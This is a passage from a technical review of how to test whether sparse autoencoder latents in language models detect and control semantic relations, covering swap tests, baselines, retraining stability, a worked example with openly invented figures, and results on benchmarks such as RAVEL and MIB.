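The previous section's tests select latents by when they fire, but Arad and colleagues found that latents chosen this way are often a poor choice for changing the model's output. They gave each latent two scores, one for its relation to the input and one for its effect on the output. To prepare for the scoring, they listed the 20 output tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most, using the logit lens, which treats the direction as if it were the model's final activation vector.

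The input score measures detection. It is the share of sentences, out of up to 100 on which the latent fires strongly, whose highest-activation token is on the latent's list.

The output score covers control. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and activated the latent strongly. Of the 20 tokens on the list, they took the one the model now ranked highest and computed

P = (1 − r/V) × p

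where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the latent activated minus P without it.

They scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Most latents scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, or low on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores of the last third. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. When they activated it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" latent, in layer 22, had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0.

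Even the few latents with high scores on both measures often didn't produce the word they detected. A latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses", which often follows "contact". A latent that fires on "born" could similarly promote the word "in" instead of helping to retrieve a birthplace.

Arad and colleagues then generated texts with each latent activated and counted how many words from that latent's list of tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random did not change the average significantly. The comparison is partly circular, since the output score and the word count use the same list.

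A test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent because a language model judges whether the text expresses a described concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, gains of 86% and 21% over the team's own unfiltered run. The paper reports a two- to threefold gain because it compares its results with lower scores from the original benchmark.

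The input score is a narrow measure of detection. A latent that activates on birth-city questions, however they are worded, and promotes city names would have a low input score, because the words that activate it aren't city names. The score may also depend on the model. Liu and Deng point out that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to predict output tokens, whereas Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices. In Llama's early layers, many latents had encoder weights that matched a group of input tokens, but hardly any had decoder directions that pointed to a coherent group of output tokens. Arad and colleagues' input score would probably miss latents that match only input tokens. Their results therefore don't rule out latents that both detect and control a relation, particularly in middle layers, where both scores were low.

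Other experiments support the more general point that activation is a poor guide to influence. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, had Gemma-2-9B answer questions about short passages and kept those it got right. They removed latents chosen either by average activation or by estimated influence on the answer, using the approximation

influence of latent i ≈ zᵢ × ∂p/∂zᵢ

where p is the model's score for its answer and the derivative measures how fast it changes with the latent. Removing the most active latent left 94.8% of answers correct, while removing the most influential one left 80.5%. With ten latents, the figures were 91.8% and 51.2%. Removing the least influential latent left accuracy at 100%, so reconstruction error can't explain the drops. But they estimated influence on the same question and answer that they then scored, which favours their method. The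 result shows which latents mattered for individual answers, not that any of them controls a relation in general.

Shu and colleagues also tried something close to a swap test. They replaced the influential latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, and checked whether the model answered the second question. The best success rate was 8.0% when they chose latents by influence and 4.6% when they chose them by activation.

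*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports, across several methods and tasks, that choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Latents with directions close to a probe for the behaviour worked about equally well. This suggests that the behaviour was split over several latents and that choosing only those with the highest correlations would miss some of them.

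If a latent selected by its F1 score fails the swap test, another latent might still control the relation. Looking for it requires a second search, which ranks latents by their effect on the answer. Running a swap for each of 10,000 latents on hundreds of questions would be slow, but a gradient gives a first estimate. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the activation vector, of the target answer's logit minus the original answer's logit. Adding latent j changes this difference by about α(g · dⱼ). One backward pass through the model gives g for a question, and the tester can then rank all the latents by their average estimated effect across questions. Because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, the tester should run real swaps for the top 50 or so. The whole search has to use the selection questions, because the score of the best of 10,000 latents will again be partly due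 to luck.

The tester can then compare the two searches on the test questions. If the same latent is best both at detecting university questions and at producing the right university in swaps, that is good evidence for a binding that works in both directions. If latent 212 detects the questions and latent 5,870 changes the answers, the relation involves at least two latents. Reporting the F1 score of the first and the swap success of the second as results for "the university latent" would wrongly imply that a single latent achieved both.

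## Deciding how strong a claim the results support

The statement "latent 412 represents the relation 'university'" could mean only that this latent fires on questions about where people studied. It could also mean that the language model has its own unit for this relation, which any good SAE would find. Two other readings fall between these in strength. The table lists all four claims from weakest to strongest, and each one includes those above it.

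| Claim | Results it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent detects the relation. | It fires on questions about the relation and on few others, with new people and new wordings. |
| It controls which relation the model answers. | Activating the same latent makes the model give that relation's correct answer for each person, and removing it makes the model fail. |
| The match is exclusive across the whole list. | Every relation has a latent that passes both tests, no second latent does the same job, and no matched latent affects another relation. |
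| The match is a property of the model. | The same matches appear in SAEs trained with other random seeds, sizes and types. |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about the insides of models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Its three levels, from lowest to highest, are association (whether two things occur together), intervention (whether changing one changes the other) and the counterfactual (whether this particular answer would have been different). Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. A claim that a latent detects a relation needs evidence of association, while a claim of control needs evidence from intervention. Exclusiveness is a separate question, because showing that one latent can change an answer doesn't rule out others that also can. Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers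 could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false findings.

In *Position*, another paper with the same short title, Lin and Liu (2026) write that a causal claim about a single latent assumes that the SAE has found the model's own directions, that its latents don't break down further, that each stands for one concept, and that no relevant latents are missing. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section on such assumptions. A check of 30 papers found none either, but the coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed a section in the main text. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if it fails. For a one-to-one claim, the obvious assumption to test is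 that no other latent does the same job.

The third claim is also statistically harder to support, because every relation has to pass. With six relations and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 26% if the errors are independent. Using 99.2% intervals lowers this chance to 5%.

### Both directions, with the same latent

Arad and colleagues found that latents that score well on detection often score badly on control, and vice versa. Suppose that on university questions the activation vector contains two perpendicular directions, u and s. Later layers use u to look up the university, while s always appears with u but has no effect on later layers. A latent whose encoder weights and decoder direction both point along s will detect every university question without affecting the answer. A latent that fires only on campus descriptions, but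 has a decoder direction close to u, will not detect the questions but could still pass the swap test.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that Pythia-70M marks plural nouns with more latents than affect the verb.

The second claim needs a removal test as well as a swap test, because a latent that can change the answer may not be one the model normally relies on.

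A claim about one latent requires held-out results for that same latent in both directions, with its threshold and strength already fixed on the selection questions. Even the way steering edits are scaled can break this rule. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the size of each edit depended on how much the latent varied on the evaluation data, so the paper treats its steering comparisons as descriptive and excludes them from its formal inference.

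It also helps to decide before testing what counts as a pass. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a latent causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds that of matched control latents, and is specific to the concept. Tests of semantic relations can use the same three conditions.

### Comparisons that give a score meaning

The simplest comparison is with a random latent that has the same firing rate. If a latent fires on a fraction q of all questions regardless of relation, and a fraction π of the questions concern the relation being tested, its expected F1 score is about 2πq/(π + q). With six equally common relations and a firing rate of 19%, this is 0.18.

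How strong a claim a latent-to-answer test supports depends partly on how many random sets of latents it uses for comparison. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how models correct themselves after an intervention pushes them off course. It reports that removing 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing latents with similar firing rates and strengths gave 4.2% across three random sets. But if the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time. With 20 random sets, that chance would fall to 1 in 21.

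*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses 20 draws and a stricter match. It keeps the tokens and the size of the change at each token, and replaces only the decoder direction with that of another latent from the same SAE. Random vectors are a less reliable control because they may do more damage simply by pointing in directions that the model's activations rarely take.

Accounting for how much removing latents changes the activation vector can reverse a conclusion. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the most rarely firing latents of a trained SAE with equally rare ones from an untrained SAE. Removing the trained latents had about 0.68 times as much effect on the model's output as removing the untrained ones, but 1.69 times as much per unit of change to the activation vector. Both differences were statistically significant.

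**Shuffled labels** show how well a search can do when there is nothing to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the original version, in which Hewitt and Liang trained a probe on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. (They call the difference selectivity, which is unrelated to the ratio of effects in the previous section.) For relations, shuffling whole wordings is better than shuffling single questions. The tester might give "Where was X born?" and "Which university did X attend?" the same label, repeat the search, and score the result on new people with the same wordings. A latent that fires on exactly one of the two wordings gets an F1 score of 0.67. A real relation should score clearly higher than such arbitrary pairs.

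**Raw neurons** are a baseline for testing whether the SAE was needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers describe its computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and small sets of neurons carried out steps such as mapping a city to its state. If the best neuron detects and controls "university" as well as the best latent does, the result gives little reason to prefer the SAE.

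**A linear probe** shows how much information about the relation a linear method can find at the chosen layer. If the probe scores 0.98 and the best latent scores 0.70, the latent captures only part of that information. If both score 0.70, the problem may be the layer, the token or the questions. Latents usually score lower than probes. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are useful for, reviews tests in which they did worse than logistic regression at detecting concepts named in advance. One reason it gives is that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, not to pick out those concepts. Probes limited to the best two, five or ten latents show how many latents are needed to capture the relation.

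Tests of control, like tests of detection, need a comparison with the partly random SAEs described earlier. On the RAVEL benchmark, where an intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5, Korznikov and colleagues obtained about 0.73 with a trained SAE and 0.63 with one whose encoder was random. The SAE with the random encoder therefore achieved more than half of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing, without learning when each latent should fire. But the method could transfer many latents at once, so a random SAE might do much worse in a test limited to one latent.

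### A dictionary built with labels

A probe is a reference for detection only. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, provide one for control by building a small dictionary of directions from labelled prompts. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient, the giver, and which of them comes first. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is

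average activation vector when the recipient is Mary − average over all prompts

and likewise for every other value. Adding the three directions that apply to a sentence to the overall average gives a reconstruction, which they compared with an SAE's reconstruction in three tests:

1. **Sufficiency and necessity.** They replaced the activation vectors with their reconstructions and measured how far the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". They then took the reconstruction away, leaving only the average and the reconstruction error.
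2. **Sparse control.** They changed one attribute by removing and adding a few latents. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as when it received the real activation vector from a prompt with that change.
3. **Interpretability.** They gave each latent an F1 score for the attribute values, and for combinations of them.

The second test also measured how much of the vector each edit replaced. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could pass with a single latent swap, but that swap would overwrite all three attributes. A latent for a whole fact would create the same problem in a test of relations.

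Ordinary ReLU SAEs were markedly worse at control than the labelled dictionary when at most two latents were changed. Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse, so training mattered here. A first version under the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), concluded that SAEs fall short of labelled dictionaries, but the team had not yet tried the newer types.

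The favourable result is weak support for a one-to-one match. The SAEs that produced it were trained on the task's own sentences, and ReLU SAEs trained on general text did even worse. Control also worked best when the procedure could pick new latents for each edit, whatever they represented. This shows that one or two latents can carry an attribute in a given sentence, but not that the same latent carries it in every sentence.

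The method is easy to adapt to relations. Let uᵣ be the average activation vector on questions about relation r, minus the average over all questions. The swap from birth city to university is then

x′ = x − u_birth city + u_university

If the labelled swap succeeds in 95% of trials and the best latent in 30%, the SAE has failed to isolate a signal that exists. If neither succeeds, the layer may be wrong, or the model may not use any fixed direction to select the relation. The labelled swap isn't a strict upper limit, though. In the AxBench steering test, the latents that Arad and colleagues kept after filtering outscored a direction computed from labelled averages, which scored 0.32 and 0.16 in the same two layers. Those two scores come from the original benchmark, so the comparison is not exact.

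### Retraining with other random seeds

The fourth claim requires new SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well separate training runs agree, and they propose a measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). An assignment algorithm pairs each latent i in one SAE with a different latent m(i) in the other. Then

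PW-MCC = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

where n is the number of latents and d and d′ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs. Unlike the MCC described earlier, this measure uses neither labels nor activations. For three pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, it is 0.70, although one of the latents has no real counterpart. A tester of relations therefore needs the values for the matched latents as well as the average.

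Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and obtained a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Frequent latents were much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.964 for the 33 most frequent and 0.514 for the 127 rarest. So a relation that is rare in the training text may have an unstable latent even in an SAE with a good average. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the average was 1.7 for the pairs with the least similar directions and 8.3 for those with the most similar.

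These figures are favourable because the team chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. On artificial data with 16 known directions, TopK SAEs recovered the directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard type, but the TopK SAEs had exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity. In another experiment, with twice as many latents as true directions, the SAEs still matched the true directions well (0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77). When there are more latents than directions, several latents can match the same direction well, and different runs settle on different ones. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that either SAE is wrong.

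Fewer latents count as shared under a stricter criterion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs for Pythia-160M, and 30% between larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs, the opposite of Song and colleagues' ranking. The two teams used different measures, SAE sizes and ways of choosing settings, so neither ranking is safe to assume for a new SAE.

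Sparsity also has a large effect on how many latents recur across training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels. The share of latents with a counterpart in both other runs was 64% with 64 latents active per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. These stable latents also tended to fire on the same tokens as their counterparts, with a median correlation of 0.90. This is more encouraging than the low overlap that Nelson and colleagues measured, but it covers only latents whose directions already matched across runs, and all the runs saw the data in the same order.

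Lim and colleagues also used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. This could help a tester who can't retrain, but the prediction doesn't replace repeating the test.

That test should repeat the whole procedure in each new SAE, from finding the best latent for each relation to measuring detection and swaps on held-out questions. Some of the new SAEs should have a different size. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.

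A latent that doesn't recur can still be useful. A trained SAE is a fixed calculation on the model's activations, so a latent that detects university questions will keep detecting them, and a person can use it to monitor or steer that model. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents unique to one run were easy to interpret, and they regard an SAE as one useful way among several to divide up activation space. Song and colleagues also accept single runs for exploration. But the tester can't reuse the latent's label in another SAE or conclude from the latent that the model has a unit for the relation.

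The failure may also be limited to individual latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. But the directions in that smaller group together spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. If the "university" relation occupies such a region, one run might divide it between two latents and another between three. The tester could then claim that the model represents the relation in that region, but not that one latent stands for it.

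### A worked verdict

This example uses the small design from earlier, with six relations and an SAE with 10,000 latents. The tester uses the selection questions to choose latent 412 for "university" and to set its threshold and strength. All the figures below are invented and, unless stated otherwise, refer to the 1,200 questions with new people and new wordings, 200 for each relation. The model answers all of these questions correctly without intervention, and nobody in the test worked at the university they attended.

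The swap test has 200 trials, two for each of the 100 new people. Each of the other five relations supplies the starting question in 40 trials.

| Relation in the question | Latent 412 fires (of 200) | Correct after removing it (of 200) | Successful swaps to university (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| university | 184 | 138 | – |
| employer | 40 | 172 | 26 |
| birth city | 3 | 199 | 36 |
| work city | 2 | 200 | 35 |
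| birth year | 0 | 200 | 37 |
| death year | 1 | 200 | 36 |

**Detection.** The first claim holds. The latent fires on 230 questions, 184 of them about universities, so its precision is 0.80. Its recall is 0.92 and its F1 score is 0.86. A random latent with the same firing rate would have an F1 score of 0.18. The best latent in an SAE with a random encoder scores 0.58, and the best raw neuron scores 0.63. A linear probe scores 0.98, so the latent misses some of the available information. On new people with the original wordings, latent 412 scores 0.90, while the best latent for a random pair of wordings scores 0.67.

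**Control.** The swap succeeds in 170 of 200 trials, or 85%. A 95% interval for a success rate p in n trials is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

which gives 0.79 to 0.89. This treats the trials as independent. If both trials with the same person always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 100 trials, and the interval would be 0.77 to 0.91. Either way, the result is far above the controls. The directions of 20 other latents, added at the same length, succeed in at most 6 trials, and scoring each answer against another person's university gives 11 successes. The swap built from labelled averages succeeds in 188.

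The weakest result is for employer questions, with 26 successes in 40 (an interval of 0.50 to 0.78). This is also the most demanding case, because both relations have an organisation as their answer. Even so, a latent that represented only "the answer is an organisation" would be very unlikely to produce the right university for 26 people. The second claim also holds, because removing latent 412 eliminates 62 correct answers about universities, while subtracting the same length along other latents' directions eliminates at most 5.

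Latent 412 fires on 40 employer questions, and removing it makes the model fail on 28 of them. It is therefore involved in answering some employer questions, which violates exclusiveness, the condition that each latent corresponds to only one relation.

Removing the original latent has only a modest effect on university questions, which suggests that it has a duplicate. A search finds latent 7,031, which fires on 150 university questions and 10 others, for an F1 score of 0.83. Swaps with it succeed in 96 of 200 trials. Removing it alone loses 24 correct answers about universities, and removing the original alone loses 62, but removing both loses 180. Each latent can therefore largely make up for the loss of the other, which violates "one latent per relation".

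The third claim fails, however good the results are for the other five relations. The tester could report the two latents as a group, but that would be a different claim. Merging "university" and "employer" into one relation at this stage would change the list to fit the result.

The third and fourth claims both fail because the match isn't exclusive, but retraining can still show where the overlap comes from. The tester trains four more SAEs with new seeds. Three of them contain a latent that has a decoder similarity of at least 0.88 to latent 412 and scores similarly in both tests. All three latents also fire on some employer questions, so the overlap with "employer" is unlikely to be an accident of the first run. The fourth SAE splits the relation between two latents. The overlap could reflect how the model represents the two relations, or a training incentive that all the SAEs share.

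The tester can report that, in this SAE, latent 412 detects questions about a person's university and can make the model answer them. The tester should add that latent 7,031 performs much of the same function and that latent 412 also affects some answers about employers.

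## What the tests find in ordinary sparse autoencoders

Most published evidence on ordinary SAEs comes from partial tests. Some studies test relations but change hundreds of latents at once, while others change single latents but test concepts such as tense and sentiment rather than relations. The largest group tests whether latents can separate two attributes of the same entity, such as a city's country and its continent. These studies find much usable information in the latents, but none finds the single, exclusive latents that a one-to-one match requires.

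### Relations between words

Diera and Scherp looked directly for latents that represent semantic relations between words. They took four relations from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary: synonymy (happy and joyful), antonymy (happy and sad), hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal") and hyponymy (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). For each relation they drew 1,000 word pairs, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put every pair into three neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

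The researchers used public SAEs for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each relation, they ranked the latents by the size of their weights in a linear probe, then tried groups of 32 to 327 latents (327 is 1% of the 32,768 in an SAE). They looked for the smallest group that had at least 90% of the effect of 327 latents on the probe. That group had 256 latents in Llama and 296 in the other two models. If a handful of latents had encoded each relation, 32 would have been enough. But 256 isn't a minimum, because a probe that can use every latent tends to spread its weights over correlated ones.

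Diera and Scherp then made two kinds of change. They injected a relation's group of latents into sentences about unrelated words, and they set the group to zero in sentences about words that did have the relation. The results for Llama were:

| Relation | Unrelated pairs that switched to this relation after injection (net) | Pairs that lost this label after removal | Change in the probe's margin after removal |
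|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% | −0.35 |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% | −0.94 |

The margin is the probe's score for the relation minus its score for the strongest of the other three, in standardised units.

They conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly, so that it survives the removal of many latents, whereas hyponymy depends on a small set. The evidence is mixed. The margin fell about five times as far for hyponymy, but similar shares of pairs lost their label (35% and 41%). Those shares also count only pairs that the probe had labelled correctly before the removal, and probes on Llama's activation vectors were already more accurate for hyponymy (84% against 75% at the best layer). Both groups contained 256 latents, so the experiment doesn't show directly that hyponymy needs fewer.

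A larger limitation is that all these effects are changes in a probe's output, as Diera and Scherp acknowledge. They chose the latents with the largest weights in the probe, so a large effect on that probe is close to guaranteed. Random groups of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, but random latents mostly have small weights in the probe, so this control is weak evidence that Llama uses the chosen ones. The reported layer was also the one with the largest effect. The changes were much weaker in the smaller models, with injection switching at most 9% of pairs in GPT-2 and 25% in Pythia.

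Two further checks suggest that the probes responded partly to something other than the relation. When Diera and Scherp reversed the two words and swapped the expected label to match, accuracy on Llama fell from 89% to 65% for hyponymy and from 88% to 81% for hypernymy. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should have been equally accurate in both orders. In a new sentence frame, "A occurs with B", the average effect of injection fell from 72% to 48%.

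The task also differs from answering a question about a birth city because "Consider dog and animal together" does not require the model to work out how the words are related. Weak or scattered latents for hypernymy in such sentences therefore do not rule out cleaner latents for a relation the model has to use.

### One latent and what else it moves

Mueller and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on single latents, although it tested voice, tense, sentiment and domain, which are properties of sentences and not relations. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so every label was known. Voice and tense had two values each, sentiment had three, and domain had four (news, science, fantasy and other). They trained several types of SAE on sentences from this grammar, using Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some training sets, they made positive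 sentiment and the science domain occur together more often than chance to see whether the SAEs would fail to separate them.

In the detection tests, most latents were informative about only one concept, which supports half of the one-to-one claim. But the concepts were spread over many latents. A probe's performance generally kept improving until it could use about ten latents, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

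Vocabulary may explain the number ten. The grammar expresses positive sentiment through words such as "brilliant" and "remarkable", and latents for individual words would each cover part of the concept. Relations have the same problem, since a question can ask for a birth city with "born", "native" or "birthplace".

Mueller and colleagues then activated the latent that correlated best with each concept value. The latents raised the log-odds of their own concept, but they also changed the log-odds of the others. The researchers had expected few side effects because most latents followed one concept, and had thought that failures would come from latents too weak to change their own concept. The table gives average independence and selectivity, with the highest value for any single concept or latent in brackets. Both ratios can exceed 1.

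| SAE type | Correlation between science and positive sentiment in training | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
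| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

(A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of activation vectors instead of the vectors themselves.)

Every average selectivity is below 1, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect, though individually they were smaller. The four concepts have 11 values, and leaving out a latent's own concept leaves about eight in the sum. A selectivity of 0.45 therefore corresponds to an average side effect of roughly 1/(0.45 × 8) = 0.28 times the intended one. The sum also tends to count a side effect more than once, because pushing a sentence towards the active voice usually pushes it away from the passive. Even so, a latent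 whose average side effect is about a quarter of its main effect doesn't control only one concept.

The effects of two latents activated together added up (R² was between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects didn't come from latents interfering with one another.

The result also does not seem to depend on choosing latents by what they detect. Arad and colleagues' work, described earlier, suggests that such latents are often the wrong ones for control, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with latents chosen by their estimated influence on the final-layer probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

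The main experiment set each latent to five times its highest activation in the training data, far outside normal use, and measured the effects with a probe. The sentences were also much more uniform than ordinary text. But the SAEs had trained on exactly these sentences, in which only four concepts varied, so a clean match should have been easier to get than for dozens of relations in a general-purpose SAE.

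### Country against continent

The RAVEL tests deal with facts and measure the model's answers instead of a probe's. In most of them, however, a learning procedure selects a set of latents for each attribute. A poor score is therefore strong evidence against any single latent encoding which country a city is in, but a good score would support only the claim that some group of latents encodes it.

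The first results, from 2024, were poor. The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained on Llama2-7B scored 52.8 out of 100 overall for new cities, against 56.8 for sets of neurons (individual entries of the activation vector). The overall score is an average, and the SAE failed in opposite ways on different attributes. Copying the latents for language left other attributes intact in 92% of trials but changed the language in only 5%. Copying the latents for country changed the country in 70% but left the other attributes intact in only 40%.

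Chaudhary and Geiger made the test easier in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They kept 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 identified correctly when given five worked examples. From these they formed 1,600 pairs of cities for each attribute. For each kind of unit, they learned a mask that selects which units to copy from one city to the other, to change the country but not the continent, or the reverse. They split the pairs at random into training and test data, so the same cities could appear in both.

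They compared four public SAEs with neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that uses the desired answers to learn new directions for the purpose. In each cell below, the first score is for changing the country and the second for changing the continent:

| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
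| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on the model's output | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on output and later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

The DAS scores show that GPT-2 holds the two attributes in separable directions. The best SAE only matched neurons, and the others did worse. Poor reconstruction caused part of their deficit. GPT-2 kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities with the Bloom SAE's unedited reconstruction at layer 1, but 95% with the OpenAI SAE's.

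Even with scores near 72, neither the neurons nor the OpenAI SAE's latents separated country from continent very far. Copying everything from one city to another would always change the country, and would leave the continent right whenever the two cities shared one. The results for neurons at layer 1 look much like that. The mask for changing the country copied 89% of all neurons, and produced the intended country in 96% of cases but kept the continent right in only 46%. The mask for changing the continent copied just 12% of neurons, and preserved the country in 97% of cases but produced the intended continent in only 48%. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies were almost the same, at 95% and 51% for the first mask and 97% and 49% for the second.

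The masks also covered far more than one latent each. The OpenAI SAE's mask for changing the country copied 1.5% of all the SAE's latents, or about 70% of those active on the cities.

### Newer autoencoders on the same benchmark

Scores have risen since then. Karvonen and colleagues included RAVEL in SAEBench and ran it on seven types of SAE, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Their version covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It trains the masks on 7,000 examples and scores them on another 3,000. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input from each of several nested sets of latents, scored highest in the usual range of sparsity. ReLU SAEs, the original type, scored lowest.

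*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit of SAEBench, reports a RAVEL score of 0.706 for a widely used public SAE with 65,000 latents from Google's Gemma Scope collection. The intended attribute changed in about 68% of trials, which implies that the other attributes stayed the same in about 74%. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports almost the same score, 0.717, for an SAE trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. The supervised reference in SAEBench scored 0.87. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, so the Gemma Scope SAE's gain over that baseline was a little over half of the reference's.

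Comparing 0.706 with Huang and colleagues' 0.528 overstates how much SAEs have improved, because the tests differ. Huang and colleagues chose latents with a linear probe, while SAEBench learns the mask from the effects of the edits. The language models and some of the attributes also differ. Even Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a random encoder, described earlier, reached 0.63 on RAVEL.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on equal terms, is less favourable to SAEs. It used public SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and scored how often an edit produced the expected answer about a city. Half of the questions asked about the attribute being changed and half didn't. The figures are percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

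| Units copied | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| A learned set of neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| A learned set of SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
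| The whole activation vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Averaged over layers, latents did slightly worse than neurons in all six cases. For a city's country in Gemma-2, latents at their best layer did no better than copying the entire vector without separating out the country. *MIB* found the same ordering on most of its other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and concluded that SAE latents are generally no better than neurons for locating known variables.

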